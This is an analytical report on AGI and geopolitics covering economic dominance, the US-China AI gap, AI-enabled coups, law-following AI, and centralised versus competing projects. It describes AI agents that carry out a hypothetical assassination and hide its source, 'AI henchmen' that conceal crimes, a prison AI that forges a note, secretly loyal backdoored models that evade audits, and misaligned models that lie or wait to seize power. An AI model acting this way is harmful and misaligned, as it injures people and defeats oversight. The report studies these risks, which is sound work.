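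### The economic route

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm.

Suppose a country starts with 26% of world output and doubles its output every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If world output is 100 at the start, then after n years that country produces 26 × 2ⁿ and the rest of the world produces 74 × 1.03ⁿ.

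| | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26 | 74 | 26% |
| After 1 year | 52 | 76 | 41% |
| After 2 years | 104 | 79 | 57% |
| After 3 years | 208 | 81 | 72% |
| After 5 years | 832 | 86 | 91% |

Forethought's rough guess is that factories, robots and other physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. No large economy has ever grown that fast. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years, and most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

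The leader's share depends as much on everyone else growing at only 3% as on the leader's own doubling. If everyone else got the same technology after seven months and began doubling too, the leader's share would stop rising at about 34%. If they got it after three years, the share would stop rising at 72%.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as the economy gets larger, which is more extreme than steady doubling. After AGI, a country can spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which do the work of producing more output to spend. Forethought illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Here, a country's growth rate is always k times its current output.

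Suppose two countries do not trade with each other or share technology, and each country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output. One starts with 25 units of output and at first grows by 5% a year, while the other starts with 20 units and grows by 4%. After ten years they have 50 and 33 units, and after nineteen years they have 500 and 83. The equation has to fail before year 20, when it gives the larger country infinite output, but a modest lead has already become overwhelming. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this divergence to the Tour de France, where the distance between riders grows when they reach a downhill stretch, even though the gap in time stays the same.

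Trade changes the result, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if every country got AGI at once, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, and Forethought finds it plausible that a lead in AI could take the United States past half on its own.

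A country that was far ahead could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the energy that doesn't, and other countries could not win it back later just by catching up in technology.

### Why a lead might not last

Ideas can improve faster than physical industry can grow. Forethought considered whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company that started with $1 trillion of physical capital and had nine months before competitors caught up would have to double its capital every month to exceed the roughly $400 trillion that everyone else owns. Forethought would bet against this happening immediately after AGI, although it later came to think it more plausible after an intelligence explosion in software.

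Imported chips are another weakness. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. TSMC depends on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country doubling its output each year would recover in about nineteen months, so a determined government might accept the loss. It could also avoid most of the damage by reducing its dependence gradually.

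The commercial pressure to sell AI abroad may be harder to resist. AGI would make intellectual work cheap in the United States, but most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are elsewhere. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, such as those in Germany, whose employees would follow AI instructions to build better robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To stop this, Washington would have to ban some of the most profitable sales American companies had ever made, and perhaps lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

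Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It thinks a US-led bloc might make that effort against authoritarian countries, as it already does to some extent with chips, or that a small group might do so after seizing power. Private companies would have little reason to withhold the technology on their own, but a government that controlled AI could refuse sales that competing companies would make. Government control would therefore make world dominance more likely even if it did nothing to improve the technology. Many Americans, though, would object to shutting out other democracies and making themselves poorer by doing so.

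Secrets are also hard to keep. Forethought points out that OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think, which made similar systems much easier to build. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for China's progress.

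In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one argument against relying on technology to spread between countries is that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. During an intelligence explosion, a method that took a year to steal might be obsolete by then. Stolen model weights are an exception, because the thief would catch up with the leader on the day of the theft, so security would matter more than almost any advantage in research.

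Sytsma (2026), in the RAND study *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tested when an early lead grows and when it fades. The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. The economies returned to parity in about a fifth of the simulations. In 39% to 62%, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment adjusted, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

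These figures are not probabilities, because most of the simulated worlds had an intelligence explosion by assumption. Sytsma drew the number that governs self-improvement evenly from a range in which five-eighths of the values produce one. The model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and stays reliable and under control.

The comparisons between simulations are more useful. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of the cases that reached a hundredfold gap. In nearly all the rest, the leader pulled away by spending its extra income on hardware, which let it use more AI and learn from that use. Sytsma also had the follower restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but only 12% of those with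 one, so rivals who believed these results would want to act early.

### Futures with several winners, or none

Some sceptics doubt that a lead would be worth much even if a country could keep it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A country with AGI would need to find valuable tasks that AGI did more cheaply than the alternatives, which might not always be possible. CNAS also thinks AGI could shift the balance of power through loss of control or political upheaval, either of which could weaken the country that had it.

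For another RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature, interviewed AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then imagined eight futures.

| Result | Several developers in a close race | One developer ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
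| Its adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| AGI development stops | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In the coalition scenario, companies and laboratories in the United States, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. Defensive uses keep pace with offensive ones, so the military balance does not suddenly collapse. The United States and its allies gain an advantage because they adopt the technology quickly and restrict chip exports, but China still has its own AGI. The United States and its adversaries might also both gain power over everyone else. Pavel and colleagues did not give this outcome its own row because such a change usually favours one side.

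They chose these futures for their importance and did not claim that they were the most likely, so the number of boxes in each row is not a measure of the odds. Their doubt about the value of being first is a more serious challenge to the idea of a decisive lead. They say it is unclear whether technical leadership in AI brings a geopolitical advantage, since a fast follower might get the same benefits. But they add that a follower without enough computing power might never catch up.

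### How far ahead is the United States?

By most direct tests, the United States leads China in AI by several months. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

Government testers have reached similar results. CAISI (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre, since renamed, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was roughly equal overall to an OpenAI model from the previous December. It was closer to the frontier in hacking, where it roughly matched an Anthropic model from February. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*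 (2026) found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, was significantly worse at hacking than the latest frontier models. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hurt Chinese laboratories.

Other measures make the countries look almost equal. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3%. Percentages like these depend heavily on the test. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high school mathematics problems, against 99.5% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On a harder test of rewriting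 programs in another language, it scored 42% against 80%. Estimates of the gap in months are more useful for judging whether a country could exploit a short lead.

China's AI industry would also be hard to eliminate as a competitor. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of Chinese companies that build competitive models, whereas the main competitors at the American frontier are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One of the Chinese companies, the food-delivery business Meituan, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of June, LongCat 2.0 was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that a Chinese company can train a strong model without American hardware, but not that China can make enough chips to match American spending.

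All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. An intelligence explosion would probably begin with an unreleased model, so the relevant lead could be longer or shorter than seven months. On the public evidence, that lead would be decisive only if the explosion were very fast and nobody stole the model's weights. In a slower transition, China would have time to copy what worked.

The American lead in computing is larger and harder to copy. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. A rival that stole the weights of a superintelligence could run far fewer copies than the United States could, and would do less research with them. But Washington would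 struggle to keep this advantage if it lost access to the Taiwanese factories that make the chips.

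## Could government control end American democracy?

A government that could use superintelligence against other countries could also use it at home, where it would need much less of an advantage. No domestic opponent could defeat the US armed forces even now. A president who wanted to stage a coup would need many of the more than one million people in those forces to go along with it, but AI could make most of them unnecessary.

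### The power to refuse

Every ruler has needed soldiers, officials and workers, and sometimes they refuse to obey. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, the commanders of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal can matter even when someone else obeys. In 1973 Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it. A third official carried out the order, but the dismissal caused a public outcry, and within days Congress was moving towards impeachment.

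Amodei observes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people are often less willing to be inhumane than their rulers would like. AI that did these people's jobs would remove this check on rulers. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a Fordham Law Review article, applies similar reasoning to an elected American president.

The article describes a hypothetical election campaign in 2032. President Palmer is losing to Senator Stephens and decides to have him killed. She gives the order to an AI military adviser, which passes it to "Cyber SEAL Team Six", a group of AI agents that carries out sensitive hacking operations. The agents learn that the senator's self-driving campaign bus will cross the Mackinac Bridge in Michigan, so they take control of it and steer it off the bridge, killing everyone on board. They imitate the coding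 style of foreign hackers to hide who did it.

The table compares this with a rough guess at how many people the same operation would involve if humans did all the work.

| Step | People who could refuse today | People who could refuse in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on the order | 3 (defence secretary, head of Cyber Command, unit commander) | 0 |
| Check that it is lawful | 1 military lawyer | 0 |
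| Find the senator's route | 2 analysts | 0 |
| Break into the bus's computer | 4 hackers | 0 |
| Steer the bus and hide the source | 2 operators | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 0 |

Palmer's armed forces still have many human officers, but her order bypasses them. The murder is possible because the government had let AI advisers send orders directly down the chain of command, a sensible precaution meant to let the president control the military in a crisis if she could not reach the defence secretary.

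If each of the twelve people had one chance in five of refusing, and they decided independently, all twelve would comply only about 7% of the time (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07). The true figure would be higher, because a president can appoint loyalists and frightened subordinates copy one another. But any of the twelve could also tell a judge or a journalist, and a president could not be sure in advance that none of them would.

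Adding more AI agents would not restore this protection. A thousand copies of one model would tend to respond to an order in the same way, so whoever decided how the model treats unlawful orders would decide for all of them. This could also protect the public, because copies that reliably refused would be harder to get around than twelve hesitant human officers.

Unlike AI, people have a legal reason to refuse unlawful orders. In 2024 the Supreme Court granted presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in dissent what would happen if a president ordered SEAL Team Six to assassinate a rival. Writers in Lawfare, a legal publication, answered that the soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse whether or not the president was immune. One of them, the law professor Jack Goldsmith, calls the threat of prosecuting subordinates "a very powerful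 check" on the executive branch. That check wouldn't work on AI agents, because nobody can meaningfully punish them.

*Law-Following AI* uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the person they serve, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Such an agent would also be good at keeping its owner's crimes secret. It would not testify in exchange for a lighter sentence, its owner could erase its memory, and it might hide a crime even from its owner so that the owner could truthfully deny knowing about it. Because a president has less to fear from the courts than almost anyone else and can pardon others for federal crimes, an AI henchman serving a president would have unusually little reason to obey the law.

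For now, the government relies mostly on people to use physical force. An AI system in a data centre cannot arrest anyone, so a would-be dictator would need either robots or many cooperative police officers. But AI can also cause people to do harm unknowingly. In another of the article's examples, an AI system running a prison forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacist to withhold a prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner cannot sue the AI, which is not a legal person, or the medical staff, whom it deceived. If the state is immune as well, nobody is liable. Citizens could lose much of their legal protection this way without a coup.

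### Who could stage a coup with AI?

In an AI-enabled coup, a person or small group seizes power illegitimately, using AI to replace the people whose cooperation they would once have needed. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of Forethought, identifies three conditions that would make one easier. Developers might build AI to obey particular leaders, when it should be loyal to the law or an institution. Someone might secretly make an AI system loyal to one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people might have exclusive access to systems far more powerful than anyone else's.

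A president could openly require military AI to follow presidential orders. Because the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, this rule would look like ordinary military discipline. It might even be popular, since the obvious alternative is AI that obeys its manufacturer. Secretly making the AI loyal to the president personally would be more useful to a president who was about to leave office and wanted the army's AI to keep obeying them afterwards. A president might also reserve the best model for White House staff and use it against political opponents, who would have nothing comparable.

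An AI that openly obeyed only the head of an agency would be much less useful to that official, because the president could dismiss them. Exclusive access to a secret system would be more valuable. An official who alone understood what the system could do might play down its abilities to the president and Congress while using it to gather information about both. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years under eight presidents, partly because politicians feared what was in his files. Hoover had to rely on agents, informants and paper, but Amodei thinks powerful AI might be able to read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government.

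A small group inside a secret project would have no authority to command anyone, but its members would train the model. They could slip examples into the training data that taught it to favour them in rare situations and behave normally otherwise. The armed forces and other agencies might then adopt the model, and if it helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Secrecy would help the plotters because few outsiders could inspect their work, but secret projects leak. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project learned a great deal about the atomic bomb, and people who would betray a project to a foreign government might also report a plot to their own.

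All these plotters would run the risk that an AI system with its own goals might take the power for itself. As a reader pointed out in a reply to *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, people who used AI to seize power would have to trust it, and could not easily use other people to keep it under control. This risk should deter anyone who understands it, but it may not, because people who attempt coups tend to be optimistic.

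### Would the project destroy the democracy it was meant to defend?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a successful American project to build superintelligence would probably undermine liberal democracy in the United States. Supporters of such a project usually accept that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other country's armed forces. If so, Katzke and Futerman argue, the few people in charge of it would have the same kind of advantage over everyone else in the United States, whether they ran a company, the project or part of the national security establishment. Democracy would survive only if those people were well-meaning and competent.

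Katzke and Futerman think a race with China would increase the danger to democracy, because the project would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Aschenbrenner hopes that Americans can rely on the wisdom of the Constitution's framers, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that checks and balances could restrain such a great source of power. If nothing could, they write, the best possible outcome might be "enlightened despotism", which the framers were trying to prevent.

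This argument moves too quickly from having overwhelming force to using it. The federal government has been able to defeat any domestic opponent for well over a century, and elections have continued because so many people would have to agree to stop them. The argument therefore depends on AI that does what its controllers want without anyone else's agreement, but that AI would not have to be capable of defeating China. AI about as capable as a competent officer or civil servant could replace one, so the danger might arrive well before superintelligence, and it would remain even if the premise about military dominance were wrong.

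Katzke and Futerman do not examine how Congress, the courts, the states and voters would respond, and these are stronger obstacles than their argument suggests.

Congress would have the most influence at the beginning. A national project would need an enormous budget, and Congress could make the money conditional on independent inspectors or a ban on domestic use. Its influence would shrink if the project earned its own income or made its breakthrough before the next budget. Congress can also impeach a president, but two-thirds of the Senate must vote to convict, and senators cannot convict a president for misconduct they do not know about. In a highly classified project, perhaps a handful of them would know, and they could not discuss it openly with colleagues or voters.

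Courts depend even more on other people's cooperation. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. Truman gave back the steel mills in 1952 because he and his officials accepted that they had to obey the Supreme Court. A judge could order an AI project to stop, but if AI agents did nearly all the work, few people inside the project would have to choose between obeying the judge and obeying the president.

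A plotter who relied on human soldiers would struggle to subdue fifty state governments at once, but one with a large robot army might not. The states run elections, and together with their cities and counties they employ most of the country's police. Governors normally command the National Guard, although a president can take control of it, as Dwight Eisenhower did in 1957 to enforce the desegregation of a school in Arkansas. If the federal project kept the best AI systems to itself, the states would have nothing comparable.

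Elections give officials a reason to be careful, since a president's term ends on a fixed date and the next administration may investigate the last one. But federal elections are two years apart, while an intelligence explosion might last only months. A government that controlled people's personal AI assistants could also hold every election on schedule and still be very difficult to vote out. Amodei worries that such assistants could get to know people over several years and gradually shape their opinions.

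Emergency powers could give the first stages of a coup a lawful appearance. The National Emergencies Act allows a president to declare an emergency alone, which unlocks more than a hundred powers in other statutes. Congress can pass a law to end the emergency, but it usually needs two-thirds of both houses because the president can veto the law. The Insurrection Act also allows a president to use troops inside the country. A Chinese attack on the project's data centres would be a plausible reason to invoke both acts. Presidents have had such powers for decades without becoming dictators, which is some evidence that the existing checks work, but throughout that time they have needed people to carry out their emergency orders.

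These institutions would probably defeat a slow, visible attempt to end democracy. They would do much worse against a fast one from inside a secret project, especially if the government had already replaced most of its staff with AI that obeyed the president. Much therefore depends on what the government automates over the next few years, and whether someone first decides which orders the AI should refuse.

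### A president or a chief executive?

A company chief with the same AI might also try to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how developers use AI internally, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gain power for themselves. Governments know little about how companies use unreleased models, so the group could act quickly and in secret.

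But a chief executive has no army, police force or courts. One way to gain control of them would be to sell the government AI that is secretly loyal to him, which is riskier than giving orders. Amodei ranks four possible sources of AI-enabled tyranny and puts AI companies last, below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with competitive AI industries, and undemocratic countries that merely host large data centres. He reasons that a company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, so most of what it would need to do would be illegal or at least very suspicious. He admits that this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say, and asks for more scrutiny of companies like his.

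Forethought nevertheless prefers a government-led project to a private one in the scenario where the first AGI project becomes a de facto world government. A company would by default align its AGI to its chief executive or its governing structure. The chief executive might outwit the board, make a deal with it, or ignore it once the AGI was working. Even a board that kept control would mainly represent the largest shareholders, probably a small fraction of society. Corporate governance was not designed to handle political power, and democracy is the best system anyone has tried for doing so. Forethought also expects that the government would eventually take over a private project anyway, perhaps in a hurry. It does not claim that a government project would be better overall.

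Amodei and Forethought disagree less than they seem to, because they focus on different parts of the risk of dictatorship. Amodei's ranking is mostly about how likely a project is to escape outside control, while Forethought's preference is about how likely its leader is to become a dictator if it does. A company is less likely to escape than a government, since its own government is far stronger than it is. But if a company did escape, nothing in its ordinary rules would make it answer to the public, whereas an elected government would at least begin with a constitution and many officials who believe in it.

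Forethought's preference weakens if "government-led" means a single national project. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably be harmful because it would concentrate too much power. Rival developers have the skill and motive to expose a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model. They also have to sell their best systems to stay in business, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI. A single project could keep its best systems to itself. It would also work more closely with the White House than several companies could, since there is only one president to deal with.

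Careful design might reduce these problems. The government could, for example, let many companies adapt the project's model and compete to sell access to it, or forbid the project to lobby politicians. But Forethought points out that such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the government could drop them. Companies must sell their best products or lose customers to competitors, but a national project would have no competitors.

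Forethought is very unsure about its answer. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that a larger number of developers might find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Several companies under close public supervision look better than either a national project or companies that the government leaves alone, if the only concern is protection against dictatorship. More people would be in a position to refuse a president, and not all of them would work for the president.

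### What should democracies refuse to do with AI?

Amodei's essay proposes limits for governments as well as companies. He wants democracies to use AI for national defence, except in ways that would make them more like the autocracies they oppose. He would absolutely forbid mass surveillance of a country's own citizens and mass propaganda aimed at them. He thinks the American Constitution might not be enough to prevent such surveillance. The government could probably record every conversation in a public street without violating the Constitution, and AI could then turn the recordings into a picture of most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

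He is more permissive about fully autonomous weapons and AI that gives strategic advice, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. With such weapons, he worries most about having too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee such systems directly.

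The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of stirring up fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The contract is weak evidence of insincerity, because the company soon lost its military business over limits much like these. A more serious problem is that Amodei also wants democracies to use AI to weaken autocracies from within. A system that can find and encourage dissidents in Beijing could probably also be used to find and discourage dissidents in Ohio. Amodei recognizes this danger and compares armed democracies to an immune system that might turn on the body it protects. But a government can more easily break a rule about where it may use a tool than a rule against building it.

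### Safeguards against a seizure of power

The most direct safeguard would restore the power to refuse by building it into the AI. *Law-Following AI* proposes that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for but refuse orders to break important laws, such as core parts of the Constitution and the criminal law. An agency would have to show that an agent obeyed the law before giving it a sensitive job, much as the FBI generally will not hire people with felony convictions. Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code, but modern AI can read laws directly. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 got no higher than a B in law school exams in 2022, but by 2025 the company's o3 model was getting A+ grades (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*).

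The hard part is deciding who tells the AI what the law is. Presidents can usually find lawyers who will approve an order. In 2002, for example, Justice Department lawyers approved the waterboarding of a terrorism suspect. If the AI accepted such opinions, it would obey the president in the cases where refusal mattered most. If it rejected them, it would be overruling an elected government. The Pentagon has already treated a developer's influence over its model's refusals as a security risk. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a compromise, in which the AI predicts what a court would decide. That should work for an order to assassinate someone, but it would be less reliable for a novel use of emergency powers, because courts might not have ruled on anything similar.

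Some of what a dictator would want to do is legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that lawmakers wrote existing laws for humans, so those laws may allow acts that are harmless when one person does them but damaging when AI does them at superhuman speed and scale. For example, a police officer may legally listen to a conversation in the street, but AI could listen to every conversation in the street. Human officials sometimes refuse lawful orders that they consider wrong, but an AI system that followed only the law would not. Whoever controls a model's training can also train it never to refuse.

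Developers could publish the rules they train their models to follow, which would make it harder to build AI that openly obeys one leader. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish such documents, and OpenAI's 2025 version required its models to comply with applicable laws. If a national project published a rule that its AI must obey the president in all circumstances, voters and members of Congress could object before the army started using it. But a published rule only shows what the developer claims to want. The model may behave differently, by accident or because someone trained it on other rules. A government could also classify the rules for its military models. It might have good reasons to hide how the models choose targets, but it is hard to think of one for hiding whether they would fire on Americans.

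Audits could check whether a model follows its published rules. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers built models with hidden loyalties. Testing the models from the outside caught few of them, though it caught more when the auditors knew whom a model served. Checking the training data worked much better. Auditors would therefore need to see that data, which a national project would guard as one of its most valuable secrets. They would also need to report to someone other than the person they might have to accuse. The Commerce Department's testers would be poorly placed to investigate a president because they have an informal line to a White House office.

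Congress and the courts could have their own access to the project's most powerful AI. A congressional committee with a few dozen staff can barely follow what a large agency is doing now, and it could not follow millions of AI agents without similar agents of its own. A judge might likewise need AI to tell whether the government's account of a classified system was true. But wider access would give foreign spies more chances to steal the model, and it would not by itself let anyone stop the project. If Congress used copies of the executive branch's model, those copies would also share any hidden loyalty in the original. Congress would be safer using a system from another developer, which is one more reason not to merge all the developers into one project.

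Finally, the law could divide authority over the AI among several bodies. One might control the computers while another had to approve any change to the model's values, so that no official acting alone could retrain it to obey them. Foreign partners could hold one of these powers. Dividing authority would slow decisions, which might be a serious problem in a war or if the AI began to misbehave. To limit that risk, the law could let any one body shut the system down but require several to agree before changing it.

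Dividing authority achieves little if one person can dismiss everyone who holds a share of it. No American officer can launch a nuclear missile alone, for example, and crews must confirm that an order is authentic, but the president can order a launch without anyone's approval. To divide authority over AI more effectively, Congress would have to give some of it to people the president could not remove. A president would probably challenge such a law in court as an attack on the powers of the commander in chief, and might win.

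## Would a government project make losing control of AI more or less likely?

Giving one person authority over superintelligence would make a dangerous training run easier to stop. Today a president who wanted American companies to pause would have to persuade or compel several chief executives, each afraid that the others would carry on. In a national project, the president could stop the work with one order. The same authority would make a dictatorship easier to establish, but some people would accept that higher risk if the power to stop training made losing control of AI much less likely.

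Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined this trade-off in Forethought's 2024 note on whether the West should have just one AGI project. They defined centralization as the US government merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader, so that only one organization trains frontier models from scratch. They found the overall effect "very unclear". They leaned against centralization because it concentrates power, and did not expect it to make an AI takeover much less likely. They put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many researchers' estimates, and acknowledged that a higher figure might favor centralization.

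### Five developers or one?

A reader commented online that Davidson and Hadshar had missed an important argument for fewer projects. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both safe and unsafe AI systems. The reader argued that people should draw as few balls as possible, because destroying things is easier than protecting them and so one unsafe system could be enough to disempower humanity.

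Suppose five companies are trying to build superintelligence, and each has an independent 5% chance of a catastrophic failure. The chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.95⁵, or 77.4%, so the total risk is 22.6%. A single project as careful as each company would have a risk of 5%. It would be more dangerous than the five companies together only if its risk were above 22.6%, about four and a half times the risk from one company.

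That threshold assumes that the failures are independent and that nobody can contain one. The table shows what happens when those assumptions change but each company still has a 5% chance of failing.

| Assumption | Total risk from five companies |
|---|---|
| Failures are independent and nobody can contain them | 22.6% |
| A flaw that all five share causes 3 percentage points of each company's 5% | 12.6% |
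| A shared flaw causes every failure | 5% |
| Failures are independent, but other developers contain half of them | 11.9% |
| Failures are independent, but other developers contain four-fifths of them | 4.9% |

A single project is safer only if its own risk is below the figure in the right-hand column.

AI companies are quite likely to share flaws, because they hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. If the alignment method they all use stops working once models reach a certain level of ability, all five companies will fail together. A merged project would probably have used the same method, so merging would not have prevented the failure.

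Davidson replied that one safe project might keep the others from causing a disaster, whereas the reader's urn argument assumed that a single unsafe project would cause one. A careful company could find a reliable alignment method and share it, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show competitors that safe development was commercially viable. Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

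The reader thought a shared alignment solution would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk, but doubted that a company would give such valuable knowledge to its competitors. The reader also thought a safe system would offer little protection if someone else built an unsafe one three months later. Davidson partly agreed. He expected safe AI to defeat unsafe AI easily at the abilities of late 2024 and the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. In the table, other developers might contain most failures at first but very few later, so the case for a single project would get stronger as AI approached superintelligence.

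A single project would also draw from the urn more than once, because it would train a series of models, each more capable than the last. If it trained ten and each carried a 2% risk, its total risk would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰), not far below that of the five companies. Having one project therefore reduces the risk as much as the urn argument implies only if that project trains fewer dangerous models, and a government trying to beat China might train them as fast as it could.

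Davidson later became more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but probably also better than six. With two projects, each has a competitor that can examine its work, and the total risk is just under 10% on the assumptions in the table's first row.

### Competition between American companies

Much of each company's risk of losing control of its AI may come from competition. A company that tests a model for six months may lose customers to one that tests for six weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping without worrying that a domestic rival would ignore it.

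Forethought also expects competition to do some good. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Merging the companies would not end all racing either, since teams inside the project might compete with each other.

The evidence for a "race to the top" is thin. The reader with the urn had seen little sharing of safety research that companies could use in their products. Some months later, the reader pointed out that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers had switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this counted against relying on customers, but doubted that a typical government project would do much better. Customers are especially unlikely to notice the most dangerous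 kind of misalignment, in which a model behaves well in everyday use because it is waiting for a better opportunity.

Regulation might reduce racing without a merger. Forethought suggests that companies could be required to get a central body's approval for any training run that would produce a significantly more capable model. This could help a great deal if one company was much more reckless than the rest. Suppose four companies each have a 2% risk of losing control and a fifth has a 15% risk. The combined risk is about 22%, almost the same as if all five had a 5% risk. A regulator that brought the fifth company down to 2% would cut the combined risk to less than 10% while leaving all five in business.

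The reader expected such regulation to go badly, and said that even if it worked, it would amount to centralization. This disagreement is partly about words, but a regulator would differ in practice because several companies would still hold powerful models and the knowledge to check one another's claims. However, companies do not now need the government's permission to start a training run, and good rules for such a new technology would be hard to write. Forethought lists this as one of the main ways its own conclusion could be wrong.

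### Would the United States have more time to be careful?

A country that is far ahead has time to stop and test its models, so speeding up American AI could in principle make it safer. If the United States is seven months ahead of China and pooling the companies' chips gets it to AGI three months sooner, its lead grows to ten months. It could use that time to move more slowly from human-level AI to superintelligence, the period when safety research is likely to be most useful.

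The plan fails if China responds by pooling its own chips and also gains three months. Forethought thinks this is likely, and expects a single American project to be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. Its best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify. China might also try to slow the American project by force or sabotage.

The project might also be unwilling to use its lead to pause. A government that had spent a fortune to reach AGI before China would find it hard to tell voters it was stopping for ten months, even if its lead was long enough. It would also have to know how large its lead was. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the work less cautious. The Manhattan Project even accepted a small risk that the first atomic test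 would ignite the atmosphere. A secret AI project could make the same mistake, particularly if the people estimating China's progress also wanted money to go faster.

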